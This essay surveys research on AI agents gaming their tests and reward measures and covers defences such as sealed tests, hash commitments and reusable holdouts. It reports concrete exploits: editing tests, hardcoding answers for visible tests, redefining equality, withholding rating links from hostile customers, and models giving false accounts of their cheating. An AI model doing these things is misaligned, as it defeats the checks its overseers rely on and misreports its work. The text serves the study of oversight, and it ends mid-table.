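The company wrote its definition of a solved complaint for human reviewers, but an agent built on a language model can read it too. The company could put the definition in the agent's instructions, so the agent reads it whenever it handles a complaint. It could turn the definition into a grading rubric and reward the agent in training for meeting each item. Or it could rely on general principles, such as honesty, that the model's developer wrote down and trained the model to follow.

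None of these removes the random errors that make the highest-scoring of 100 drafts look better than it is. Telling the system the aim can help only when it has a choice between achieving the aim and merely scoring well.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming tasks that force this choice. The researchers took problems from existing benchmarks and changed the automated tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by disobeying that instruction, and its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

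On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time when one expected result in the tests was wrong, and 54 percent when the tests also contradicted each other. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the value needed to pass, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

Those results came from the strictest of several sets of instructions. The loosest told models to follow the description and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so a model that cheated was arguably obeying half of its instructions. On shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with this wording. But when the researchers removed the request to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated more than 85 percent of the time. The strictest version told models to stop and explain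 if a test conflicted with the description, and not to shape their code to get past it. With that wording, o3 cheated 33 percent of the time and GPT-5 did so 1 percent of the time. Telling a model what to do when the goal and the measure conflict seems to help.

On the tasks from real projects, similar changes in wording had much less effect. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent. Letting models end a task by flagging it for a person worked better for some of them. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The company's definition already gives its agent this option, because when the agent hands over a complaint, the final result determines how the complaint is counted.

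METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which instructions hardly helped. METR added four instructions to a programming task, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often its first response described a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt said the task would help scientists whose work had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, METR could easily have missed a fall from 80 to 60 percent, but not one as large as GPT-5's, from 92 to 1 percent.

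### A customer-service agent and its ratings

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, one of which closely resembles the complaints agent. In that setting, the model answers a software company's customers and is instructed to end each conversation with a link for rating its performance. Another AI model plays the customers, some friendly and some hostile. The model being tested can raise its average rating by not giving hostile customers the link.

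The gaming score is the difference between how often the agent leaves out the link for hostile customers and for friendly ones. If it leaves out the link in 30 percent of hostile conversations and 10 percent of friendly ones, the score is 20 percentage points. The score is indirect evidence of gaming, because hostile conversations may differ in other ways. For instance, they might reach the ten-message limit more often before the agent can say goodbye. The researchers also counted negative differences as zero, so chance alone would give an honest agent a slightly positive score on average.

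In another setting, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In a third, an agent has to summarise an article whose file is empty, and a program checks only the format of its answer. Every model gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

The researchers then named the exploit in each setting and forbade it. For example, they told the customer-service agent not to choose who received the link based on how the conversation had gone. Average exploit rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but the instruction made much less difference in programming tasks with a faulty test.

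Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because a company will not know every exploit beforehand. A company that does know about an exploit can often remove it. For example, it could send the rating link to every customer itself, so the agent could not leave it out.

### How explicit do the rules have to be?

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 computer-security puzzles under three sets of instructions:

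| Instructions | Tasks on which models tried to cheat | Tasks solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No rule about cheating | 33.0% | 26.1% |
| Solve the puzzle legitimately, without looking up or reading the answer | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| A list of forbidden actions, with a warning of monitoring and automatic failure | 8.5% | 34.4% |

Some of the cheating in the first row may have been due to misunderstanding, since the models had web access and nobody had told them not to look for published answers. The rise in honest solutions suggests that models sometimes cheated on puzzles they could have solved. The strictest instructions added a list, a warning and a threat at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered.

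The effect varied greatly between models. The share of puzzles on which Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat fell from 65 percent to zero under the strictest instructions, while Qwen3 Coder Next's share stayed at 17 percent throughout. Each model tried each puzzle only once per set of instructions, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a difference of four puzzles or fewer could be due to chance. The drop for Claude Opus 4.8 was 15 puzzles.

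*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in text-based games with planted ways to cheat, such as a hidden file containing the solution. The researchers tested five models with prompts that stated the rules of the game, told the model to follow them, or explicitly forbade hacking. Cheating became less common with each stronger instruction for all five models, but never stopped entirely. It also usually became more common as the games got harder, so a company that tests its instructions only on easy complaints may overestimate how well they work.

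An agent's surroundings can also undermine its instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models working in teams. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

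Those instructions did state a success criterion, but the criterion was only the proxy. A company that tells its agent "we count closed tickets" makes the same mistake. If the agent can also read old cases in which bad closures earned credit, those examples may influence it more than a carefully written definition does.

### Rubrics and written principles

A rubric can reward more of the intended outcome during training. For the complaints agent, it could give points for giving the customer everything the company owes, paying nothing extra and saying nothing false. But training then optimises for the rubric score, as in the medical training run where the score kept rising after the quality of the answers had begun to fall.

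*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) shows how this can happen with a reasonable-looking rubric. Biddulph and Carroll used an AI model to repeatedly rewrite another model's instructions, keeping changes that earned more reward. In one task, users asked whether delusional ideas were true. If a user was sceptical of AI, a grader scored the reply on five questions, including whether it showed empathy and whether it suggested talking to a human. The rubric rewarded that suggestion in every reply to these users, and the rewritten instructions often told the model to refer them to mental health professionals. This may be good advice for many of them, but Biddulph and Carroll say that sending every user to a human would be undesirable.

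In another task, the model had to link two words through common phrases and then criticise its own answer. The grader saw the criticism along with the answer, so honest criticism could lower the score. One set of rewritten instructions told the model to call every link valid, which earned 0.63 from the grader but only 0.24 on a measure that also rewarded real self-criticism. The strategy was in plain English, so a person could read it. When the researchers had an AI model delete the offending passages from the instructions, gaming fell and the true score rose. Ordinary training would have stored the same strategy in the model's weights, where nobody could simply delete it.

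General principles, such as honesty, can also cover cases that no rubric lists. Kouremetis and colleagues cite Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic's researchers published in 2022, as evidence that developers can train models to follow written principles. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much this reduces gaming, because they cannot train the same model without the principles for comparison.

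Developers also train models to get high scores on tasks that a program can check, and that training may teach different habits. METR suggests that its tests are more like this training than like the settings in which models learn to follow principles. This could explain why models say they would never reward hack and then do it. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a different kind of test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 always agreed to follow a procedure and never followed it. A company therefore shouldn't treat an agent's promise to follow the definition as evidence that it will.

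### Why measured rates differ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. Some of the figures below come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

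| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google made both Gemini models, so a model's rate cannot be predicted from its developer alone. An average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in a few scenarios. A rate of 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others.

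Other tests can give quite different impressions of a model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of 475 runs, about the same as GPT-5.4's 14.1 percent. But Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously evaluated. The two organisations used different tasks and definitions. AISI counts any shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside the task, while METR's definition concerns exploiting bugs in the evaluation.

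The definition of hacking can greatly change the measured rate, even within one experiment. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) examines models that could write or change the function that tests their code. Late in one set of training runs, models interfered with the function in about 20 percent of responses, but only about 10 percent of all responses were "strict" hacks, which exclude failed attempts and cases where the model also solved the problem correctly. In another set, models interfered in at least 90 percent of responses at every level of difficulty, but strict hacks were 30 percentage points more common on the hardest third of problems than on the easiest. This was because more of the models' solutions to the easy problems were correct.

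Biddulph and Carroll compare broad and narrow definitions of when a model's instructions or written reasoning reveal that it is hacking. In the task about delusional ideas, the reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI and correcting those who didn't. Under the narrow definition, a text reveals the hack only if it describes treating the two groups differently. The broad definition also counts a text that expresses an intention to agree with users for any other reason unrelated to the truth. The reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning revealed the hack much less often under the narrow definition than under the broad one, while the rewritten instructions revealed it only somewhat less often.

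That comparison measures only how visible hacking is, but the same ambiguity affects counts of how often it happens. Some of the rewritten instructions told the model to agree with everybody. The researchers' measure of behaviour counted this sycophancy as hacking, although it was not the two-part strategy they had designed the task to reward. A company that wants to compare agents by how often they game their tasks should therefore define gaming before counting instances of it.

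### Goal misgeneralisation

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues described in 2022, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a platform game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour one goal over the other.

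This could happen to the complaints agent even if its reviewers never made a mistake. Suppose every customer in 1,000 training cases asks for exactly what the company owes. An agent that pays whatever customers request will get the same perfect score as one that checks the terms. If 10 of the 1,000 customers ask for too much, the first agent will still score 99 percent. Once customers discover that it always pays, perhaps 20 percent of claims will be excessive, and the agent will get all of those wrong. The company's definition was right, but its training cases did not distinguish the intended goal from an easier one. The company needs more training cases with excessive claims.

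Written instructions can help by distinguishing between goals that happened to coincide in training. But the model must apply them correctly in unfamiliar situations, and its ability to do that also depends on its training.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that habits from training may carry over to other kinds of work. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, including mathematics and programming. Gaming became 32 to 170 percent more common after training. The average increase was 301 percent in programming settings and 43 percent in the others. This does not establish goal misgeneralisation, because some of the training rewards may have been faulty. Some models also struggled with the more complicated tasks before this training and could not have carried out the exploit.

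METR describes a programming task in which an agent often wrote code to read the answers from a file, although nobody had supplied any answers. METR suspects that the model learned to do this by reward hacking in training. If so, the original reward was flawed, but the behaviour persisted in a task where it brought no reward. A better definition of success in the new task would not have removed any incentive to cheat, because there was nothing to exploit.

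### Understanding the aim and acting on it

Optimists can argue that gaming should decline as models get better at working out what people mean. The boat-racing agent had no concept of a race, whereas a language model can usually infer what the user wants from a vague request. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Very capable recent models also have the lowest rates on Gray Swan's tracker.

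A model can understand the intended outcome and still game the measure. After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, more capable models generally cheated more on tasks from real projects, but Kouremetis and colleagues found no clear relationship between capability and cheating.

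Misunderstanding probably still explains some cases. Kouremetis and colleagues report that when AISI asked models about their cheating, the models acknowledged less than half the time that it was against the rules. Some may have misread the rules, and others may have given a false answer. Clearer instructions would help only with misreading.

The evidence therefore supports the pessimists' claim that understanding is not enough, but it does not suggest that capable models are bound to game their tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped cheating on the security puzzles when its instructions listed what it must not do, and the best models on Gray Swan's tracker rarely cheat. A clear statement of the intended outcome takes almost no effort to write, so the company should give its agent one and then measure how much it helps that agent, because the effect varies so much between models.

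Low cheating rates are also weaker evidence if developers achieved them by penalising the cheating they could detect. METR warns that such training can teach a model to cheat in ways a monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and fixing those flaws, instead of punishing the model for exploiting them.

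## Keeping the final test hidden from the system

If the company with the complaints agent publishes its exact test before training, it may end up with an agent that passes the test but does little else well. If the company chooses the test after seeing the results, it can pick one the agent happens to pass. Preregistration prevents the company from choosing the test afterwards but can make gaming easier, as it did with the school contractors in Texarkana.

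The company can avoid both problems by committing to a test early and disclosing it only after the finished agent has been tested. It publishes the goal, so that customers can object to it and developers can put it in the agent's instructions. It gives the exact test to an outside body, which runs it once on the finished agent and then publishes the test with the result. Because the outside body has the original test, the company can't switch to another. The test isn't used in training, so training can't fit the agent to it.

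### Commitments that anyone can check

A company that has no outside body to rely on can publish a cryptographic hash of its test before the trial. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. After the trial the company publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the test hasn't changed. Many tests are easy to guess, so the file should include a long random number. Otherwise, someone could hash a guess and see whether it matched.

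A hash doesn't stop a company from committing to ten tests and later revealing only the one its agent passed, so readers need a complete list of its commitments. It also doesn't hide the test from the company's developers, who might train the agent on something similar, perhaps without meaning to. An outside body can deal with both problems if it keeps the list and writes the test itself.

Mathematicians used encryption in a similar way in early 2026. Scientific American reported that 11 of them had contributed problems from their own research to First Proof, a challenge for AI systems. They published the problems for anyone to attempt and uploaded encrypted proofs, to be decrypted just before midnight on 13 February. The encryption prevented AI systems from looking up the official proofs, and the organisers couldn't alter them after seeing the attempts.

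METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that can break into another organisation's systems may also be able to find a test that nobody has shown them.

### Secret measures, random weights and late choices

Manheim discusses three other ways to make a measure harder to game:

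| Method | Why gaming becomes harder | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Secret measure | People can't aim at a measure they don't know | The secret leaks with repeated use, and people lose motivation if the goal is unclear too |
| Random weights | Gaming one measure may turn out to earn little | Rewards may not match importance, and people may find them unfair |
| Choice after the results | The evaluator can drop measures that someone has gamed | The evaluator can abuse the choice, and feedback comes late |

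Secrecy works well in exams because students know the subject but not the questions, which gives them a reason to study all of it, and because teachers write new questions each year. Secrecy works badly if the people who keep the secret also benefit from good results, because they may reveal it.

Manheim suggests limiting late choices to a list of measures fixed beforehand. The evaluator may then drop some measures or change their weights, preferably through a process known to everyone in advance and carried out by someone uninvolved. But even a short list gives the evaluator many ways to cheat, since choosing any three of ten measures allows 120 combinations.

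A random draw removes that freedom if the evaluator commits to the method of drawing. For example, the company could list ten checks and use the numbers from a public lottery, held after the agent has finished its work, to choose which three to run. An agent that fails one of the ten checks would have a 30 percent chance of being caught, and one that fails two would have a 53 percent chance. Running all ten checks would be better, but it may cost too much.

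Concerns about fairness and motivation apply mostly to people. A teacher who learns in July that this year's bonus depended on something unexpected may reasonably feel cheated. With an AI agent, the problem is that it can't learn from a score it never receives. But if the company retrains the agent in response to the result, some information about the test reaches the agent.

### When uncertainty about rewards reduces gaming

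The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't predict which parts an examination would cover. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when this kind of uncertainty helps. In their model, an employer wants an employee to balance effort between two tasks, but only the employee knows which one is easier.

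Suppose an employee has ten hours, and each hour produces either 1 unit of speed or 0.8 units of accuracy. The employer promises to toss a coin once the work is done. On heads, the employee earns $3 per unit of speed and $1 per unit of accuracy, and on tails the rates are swapped.

| Employee's plan | Pay if the coin favours speed | Pay if it favours accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only speed | $30 | $10 | $20 |
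| Only accuracy | $8 | $24 | $16 |
| About 4.4 units of each | $17.80 | $17.80 | $17.80 |

A cautious employee may prefer a certain $17.80 to a gamble that averages $20, and will then do both tasks. If the employer had announced $2 per unit for each task, the employee could have earned a certain $20 from speed alone and would have had no reason to work on accuracy.

Ederer and colleagues prove that if an employer pays a fixed amount per unit of each task and the employee knows the rates, the employer can't get both types of employee to work on both tasks. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help, but randomising the rates can. In some extreme cases, randomising leaves the employer almost as well off as knowing which task the employee finds easier would. Examples are when the employee only slightly prefers one task, or when the employee strongly dislikes risk and the employer measures performance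 very accurately.

But employees want extra pay for accepting risk. Known rates are therefore better if the employer already knows which task is easier, if balanced effort isn't valuable enough, or if the employee doesn't dislike risk enough to work on both tasks.

The last condition is a problem for using random weights on AI systems. Developers usually train a system to maximise its average reward, and in the example such a system would choose only speed, just as it would if both tasks paid $2. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Contracts*, find no upper limit on how much an employer can gain from deliberate ambiguity when agents judge each action by its worst possible result. Such an agent would divide its effort, because doing so raises its worst result from $10 to $17.80. However, a developer who wants balance can get it more simply, and without secrecy, by rewarding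 the lower of the two scores. Hiding a test from an AI system is useful mainly because it keeps training from fitting the system to the test's details.

### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests to check programs written by AI agents. The benchmark, released in May 2026, has 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). Each agent gets a written description and a set of visible tests, and repeatedly revises its program to pass those tests.

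The visible tests check one feature at a time. For a database, they check separately whether the program can combine two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might need all three in a single query. The description already requires such combinations, so the hidden tests are meant to add no new requirements. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

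The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden-test results varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden results tended to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of a reference solution. However, size predicts the gap poorly in any particular case, since R² was only 0.21.

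The clearest case of gaming came from a task to write a compiler, which translates C programs into instructions a computer can run. One agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for every visible test program, and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and produced the stored answer. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software managing the run compared only visible scores, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the table.

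Extra search may make this worse. In an earlier study of agents that speed up code for graphics chips, the same team compared gains in an isolated speed test with gains in realistic use. The difference between the two success rates grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps of search to 58 after 100.

### Does the gap measure gaming?

Honest programming mistakes would also produce a positive gap, though Zhao and colleagues treat any such gap as a sign of gaming. Suppose each feature of a program works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. Tests of single features would then pass 95 percent of the time and tests that combine five features about 77 percent of the time (0.95^5), an 18-point gap without any gaming. Larger programs have more features that can fail in combination, so honest mistakes could also explain some of the gap's growth with program size.

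The researchers' own inspection supports this objection. They found few deliberate exploits and many programs whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share the necessary information. The researchers say this was not deliberate reward hacking. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if the gap largely measures skill.

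Zhao and colleagues also tried adding combinations of features to the visible tests. If agents had neglected combinations because the visible tests didn't reward them, this should have narrowed the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The database result is rough because that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points.

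A gap between visible and hidden test scores can appear even in a program whose developers never used SpecBench's tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, checking it against a standard collection of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference arose because it accepted faulty programs, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. Nobody had noticed this problem because the standard collection tests only whether valid programs run correctly.

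SpecBench's gap therefore isn't a rate of cheating, since it can also include honest mistakes. The distinction may not matter much to a company deciding whether to use a program, because the program fails either way. It matters more to developers, who might fix honest mistakes with a better model but need to change the incentives if the agent is gaming the tests.

### How repeated use wears out a hidden test

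If developers had used SpecBench's hidden scores to choose between the two compilers, they would have kept the real one. But if they made thousands of choices that way, the hidden tests would gradually become another target.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a contestant can raise their score on a hidden test without seeing any of the answers. Suppose a contest has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 1,000 lists of random answers. About half the lists will score slightly above 50 percent by luck. The contestant keeps those and, for each question, chooses the answer that most of them give. The combined list will score about 61 percent, although the contestant would still average only 50 percent on new questions.

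Researchers can also overfit to a hidden test without intending to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst looking for patterns in 10,000 variables that were pure noise. The analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the answer in both the training data and a hidden set of 10,000 cases, then combined 500 of them. The resulting model was right in more than 63 percent of the hidden cases, but its accuracy on new data was 50 percent.

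Their solution, a "reusable holdout", reveals as little as possible about the hidden cases. It works like this:

1. The analyst submits a model, and a program compares its scores on the training data and the hidden data.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, the program returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
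4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't work out exact hidden scores by submitting slightly different models. In the simulation where the data was pure noise, this method prevented the false result. When the researchers planted some real patterns in the data, the analyst could still find them.

Let m be the number of models, B the budget, τ the largest acceptable error and β the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of hidden cases needed is at most of the order

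(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))).

The number of models appears only inside logarithms in the formula, so testing many more of them requires few extra cases as long as most don't overfit. But the constants are so large that, for 1,000 models, a budget of 10, an error of 5 percentage points and a 5 percent chance of exceeding it, the theorem as stated requires about 70 million hidden cases. The simulation used 10,000 cases and looser settings than the proof allows. The formula is therefore better for understanding how the requirement grows than for deciding how many cases to collect.

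Blum and Hardt designed their method, the Ladder, for contests. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The underlying idea, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle, is that researchers care only whether they have improved on their previous best.

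With k submissions and n hidden cases, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n). With 4,000 hidden cases, going from 1,000 to 100,000 submissions makes √(k/n) ten times as large but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 9 percent. The Ladder also seems to do little harm when nobody is attacking the test. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real contest and got nearly the same rankings as the original leaderboard.

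Contestants can weaken this protection by opening extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden cases sufficient to keep the Ladder accurate grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. That could be a serious weakness if a team has thousands of AI agents that can each open an account. Blum and Hardt suggest a version of the Ladder that keeps one record for each leaderboard position instead of one for each team, so it doesn't matter who submits.

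The company with the complaints agent has a simpler option. New complaints arrive every day, so it can test each version on unused cases. This can show that an agent has learned the peculiarities of old cases, but not that its messages mislead the reviewers. To detect that, the company also has to hold back a different measure, such as the second team's slower investigation.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

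An AI agent might run 87 experiments and then produce an impressive program. Even if a hidden test confirms that the program works, another agent might have written one just as good without any experiments. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Discovery Certification Protocol to check both whether the program works and whether an agent could have matched it without the experiments.

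Before the agent starts, the researchers register the task, the model, its starting information and tools, the budget, the scoring rules and the statistical analysis. An independent authority approves the registration and holds the sealed test. The researchers lock the agent's final output before anyone sees its score. Every audit they start, finished or not, uses up part of a preset allowance for error, so they can't quietly repeat audits until one succeeds.

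The protocol has three stages, called gates:

- *Gate 1:* the output must beat a baseline on the sealed test by a minimum amount set in advance, after allowing for uncertainty.
- *Gate 2:* fresh agents with the same model, starting information and budget try to match the score. They get any web pages that the original agent read, but none of its experimental results. If a single valid attempt succeeds, the claim fails.
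- *Gate 3 (optional):* agents continue from the same point in the work, some with true experimental results and some with uninformative messages, to show whether the results help.

Ning and colleagues tried the protocol on several small tasks. In two that used real data, none of 96 fresh agents matched the original score. If every attempt has the same chance of success, this gives an upper limit on that chance, with 99 percent confidence, of

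1 − 0.01^(1/96) ≈ 4.7 percent.

An easier route could still exist. If one attempt in 100 would succeed, 96 attempts would miss it 38 percent of the time.

These two passes are also less impressive than they sound. In one task, the agent had to complete a table of 16 results for different ways of analysing data about yachts. It started with two results, chose eight more to measure and predicted the other six. The evaluator inserted the measured values into the agent's table, which guaranteed that ten of the 16 entries were right. The fresh agents had only the first two results, so it isn't surprising that the best of them scored 0.46 and the original agent 0.77. The protocol can still reject a claim, as it did in a separate packing puzzle, where a fresh agent matched the target.

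Both real-data audits were inconclusive at gate 3. New agents that repeated the work with true experimental results reached the original score in 9 of 30 attempts on the yacht data and 16 of 30 on the other task. A sealed test can therefore confirm that one output is good without showing that the agent would usually produce another as good.

Ning and colleagues ran all of these audits themselves and issued no formal certificates. Their results show that the software and the statistics can work together, and two of the audits cost only $54 and $61. They have not yet tested the protocol's independent authority, which would stop a dishonest evaluator from looking at the sealed test early or replacing it.

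## Setting thresholds in advance and revising them

The company's criterion for its complaints agent is a share of solved complaints at least 5 percentage points higher than the human team's, with no more money paid out in error. A sealed test could show whether the agent meets it, but the company would still have to decide what to do if the agent leads by 3 points, or leads by 8 while paying out too much. A full decision rule has a *threshold* for the main measure, a *baseline* to compare it with, *guardrail* measures that must not get worse, and an action for each result:

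| Result | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Lead of at least 5 points, guardrails met | Adopts the agent and checks a new sample every three months |
| Lead of at least 5 points, a guardrail missed | Fixes the fault and tests the new version on new complaints |
| Lead of less than 5 points | Keeps the human team and may test one improved version |
| No lead | Ends the project |

With 1,000 cases in each group, the measured lead has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the rule also has to specify how to account for chance. Suppose the human team solves 80 percent of its cases and the company requires only that the measured lead be at least 5 points. An agent that is no better than the team has about a 1 in 400 chance of passing, one that is 3 points better has a 12 percent chance, and one that is exactly 5 points better passes half the time. If the company instead requires the whole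 margin of error to lie above 5 points, the measured lead has to be about 8.5 points, and an agent that is truly 5 points better will almost always fail. Both rules are reasonable, but an agent with a measured lead of 6 points passes only under the first.

The guardrail "no more money paid out in error" is too strict if the company takes it literally. An agent exactly as careful as the human team would look worse about half the time by chance. With five independent guardrails of this kind, an equally good agent would pass all five only once in 32 tests. The company should allow a tolerance, such as 10 percent more money paid in error. It should base the tolerance on how much harm it could accept, then check enough cases that an equally careful agent would rarely exceed it by chance.

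### Two social impact bonds

In a social impact bond, investors pay for a public service, and a government repays them with a return only if the service achieves agreed results. In 2010 a British non-profit, Social Finance, raised £5 million this way to support men leaving Peterborough prison after sentences of less than a year.

The contract counted how often the men were convicted of new offences committed in the year after release. Counting only whether each man was reconvicted would have given staff no financial reason to keep helping him after his first new offence. The measure included all eligible men, even those who refused help, so staff could not improve the result by choosing easy cases. Evaluators matched each man with up to ten similar men from other prisons, who served as the baseline.

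Investors would be paid if a group of about 1,000 men had at least 10 percent fewer reconvictions than the matched men, or if all the groups together had at least 7.5 percent fewer. The first two groups missed the 10 percent threshold, with 8.4 and 9.7 percent fewer, but their combined figure was 9.0 percent, so in 2017 investors got their money back with a return of about 3 percent a year. There was little to object to, because the 7.5 percent rule was in the original contract and a larger sample gives a less noisy estimate. If officials had added the rule after both groups missed 10 percent, it would have looked like a favour to the investors.

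A third group never took part because the government was introducing nationwide supervision for short-sentence prisoners, which would have covered the comparison group too. A baseline can disappear for reasons unrelated to the service, so a contract should specify what happens if it does.

In Utah, Goldman Sachs and another investor funded preschool places from 2013 and earned a payment for each child who avoided special education. The programme gave children a picture vocabulary test and flagged 110 four-year-olds who scored low. Only one of them used special education in kindergarten, and the investors received about $267,000.

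The contract treated every flagged child as one who would otherwise have needed special education. Nine early-education experts who reviewed the result for *The New York Times* in 2015 doubted this assumption. Schools don't normally use such a test alone to decide who needs special education, and a child who speaks little English at home may score badly on it. If only 30 of the 110 would have needed special education without preschool, the programme prevented 29 cases instead of 109, and the payment should have been about $72,000.

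Everyone had agreed on the Utah baseline before the results came in, so nobody changed it to suit them. But the baseline was a guess about what would have happened without the preschool, and the contract included no comparison group to correct it. The preschool may well have helped the children, but the payment rule did not measure how much.

### Capability thresholds for AI models

AI developers use decision rules of this kind for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. One such threshold is the ability to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a biological weapon. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development.

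The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* how developers check models against such thresholds. The method that takes the fewest resources is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If the new model scores higher, the developer can test for a skill that experts think amateurs lack, such as performing laboratory procedures. If the model supplies that skill, the developer can have novices attempt a harmless simulation of the whole task, with and without the model's help.

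The threshold is usually a description in words, and the developer decides which test results meet it. METR reports that xAI and Magic, unlike most other companies, rely heavily on benchmark numbers. A description is closer to the real concern than a benchmark number, which is a proxy for danger. But it is harder for outsiders to check, and it leaves more to the judgement of a company that may have a product to sell.

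### Changes to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's announcements give a reason for most of the important changes since then:

| Version | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
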